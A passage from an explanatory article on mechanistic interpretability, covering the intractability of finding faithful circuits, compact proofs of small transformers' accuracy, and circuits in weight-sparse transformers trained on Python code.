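| What is a quasi-minimal circuit? | fast algorithm | open |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include a member of every faithful circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

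Computer scientists believe that problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ are harder still. These problems have two layers: here, finding a circuit and then showing that it works on every input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap in difficulty helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset can fail elsewhere.

The last question in the table is how much redundancy supports a behaviour. Finding one set of neurons whose removal changes the output is enough to answer "no", but answering "yes" requires ruling out every such set. Ruling them all out is manageable when H is small, as when He and colleagues tested every subset of 14 heads in GPT-2 small.

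The difficulty generally remains even when the network is shallow. Settling for a circuit close to the smallest size does not generally help either, since Adolfi and colleagues prove that several kinds of approximation are also intractable. They point out that ACDC runs too fast to solve the hard problems, in all likelihood, but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits can contain many useless parts.

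These results concern the worst case. Solvers for other NP-complete problems often work well in practice, and trained networks might have structure that makes them easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

### Proofs in which unexplained parts cost accuracy

A proof can also start from an explanation of the whole model. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy the number they attend to.

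Gross and colleagues wanted to guarantee a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses an explanation of the model to treat many inputs together. Wherever the explanation does not determine what a part of the model does, the proof has to assume the worst case. They compare this to an ablation that replaces unexplained parts with the most harmful possible values.

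| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Analyse attention, copying and the direct path separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation to group more inputs | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one improvement to the estimates | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Simplify attention and the direct path further | 28.3% | 2 million |

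The last three proofs need about the same amount of computation. Simplifying further did not make the proof much shorter, partly because Gross and colleagues could not find a way to analyse the copying step with little computation.

Unlike an average score, the guarantee gets worse when the explanation leaves out something that could do harm. But a low guarantee does not necessarily mean that a component is missing. The guarantee rose from 34.9% to 70.2% without any added components, once the proof could no longer assume two different values for the same number when adding up two parts of the model.

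Worst-case error estimates also build up. The model's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the final product is accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst way. The calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice, which would be a serious obstacle in a model with dozens of layers.

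A high guarantee does not prove completeness either. In the OR model, when the right answer is "on", path 1 alone produces it even if path 2 stays off. A proof would therefore need to show only one thing about path 2, that it never switches on wrongly.

### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can also train new models that are easier to check, rather than prove more about existing ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

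They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while reaching a set level of performance. They set every other node to its average value over the training data. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance.

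One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in an early MLP detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. A researcher could look for missing parts without relying on ablation by examining the other 32 edges one by one, which would be impractical in a dense model.

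A complete explanation becomes much harder for even slightly more complex behaviour. Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. But the circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the description leaves out 59 other channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges.

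The researchers also removed a few redundant components from this circuit by hand and strengthened others to compensate. They consider the redundancy harmless, and the change makes the circuit easier to read. But under Wang and colleagues' definition, a complete circuit must include those components if they can take over from others.

The follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), examines single weights rather than circuits for chosen tasks. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Many weights remain unexplained. If nearly all of them could be explained, researchers could look for everything that contributes to a behaviour by reading the weights.

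Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to ever match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

As a partial workaround, the researchers trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. This suggests that the two models represent the quotation mark in related ways, but it cannot show that the dense model has no other way of choosing the mark.

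### How large the tested models are

The largest language model Shi and colleagues tested was GPT-2 small. Its circuits beat random ones, with a 5% error rate, but failed every strict test.

The proofs cover much smaller models. Gross and colleagues' transformer has about 8,300 parameters, roughly 1/14,000 as many as GPT-2 small, and it compares numbers rather than predicting text. Hadad and colleagues' networks process images. Verifiers can prove some properties of image networks with millions of parameters, but in February 2026 Hadad and colleagues wrote that major challenges remained for transformers. OpenAI's sparse transformers do predict text (Python code), but the evidence for their circuits comes from ablation on sampled prompts. None of these projects proved that a circuit in a language model was faithful, let alone complete.
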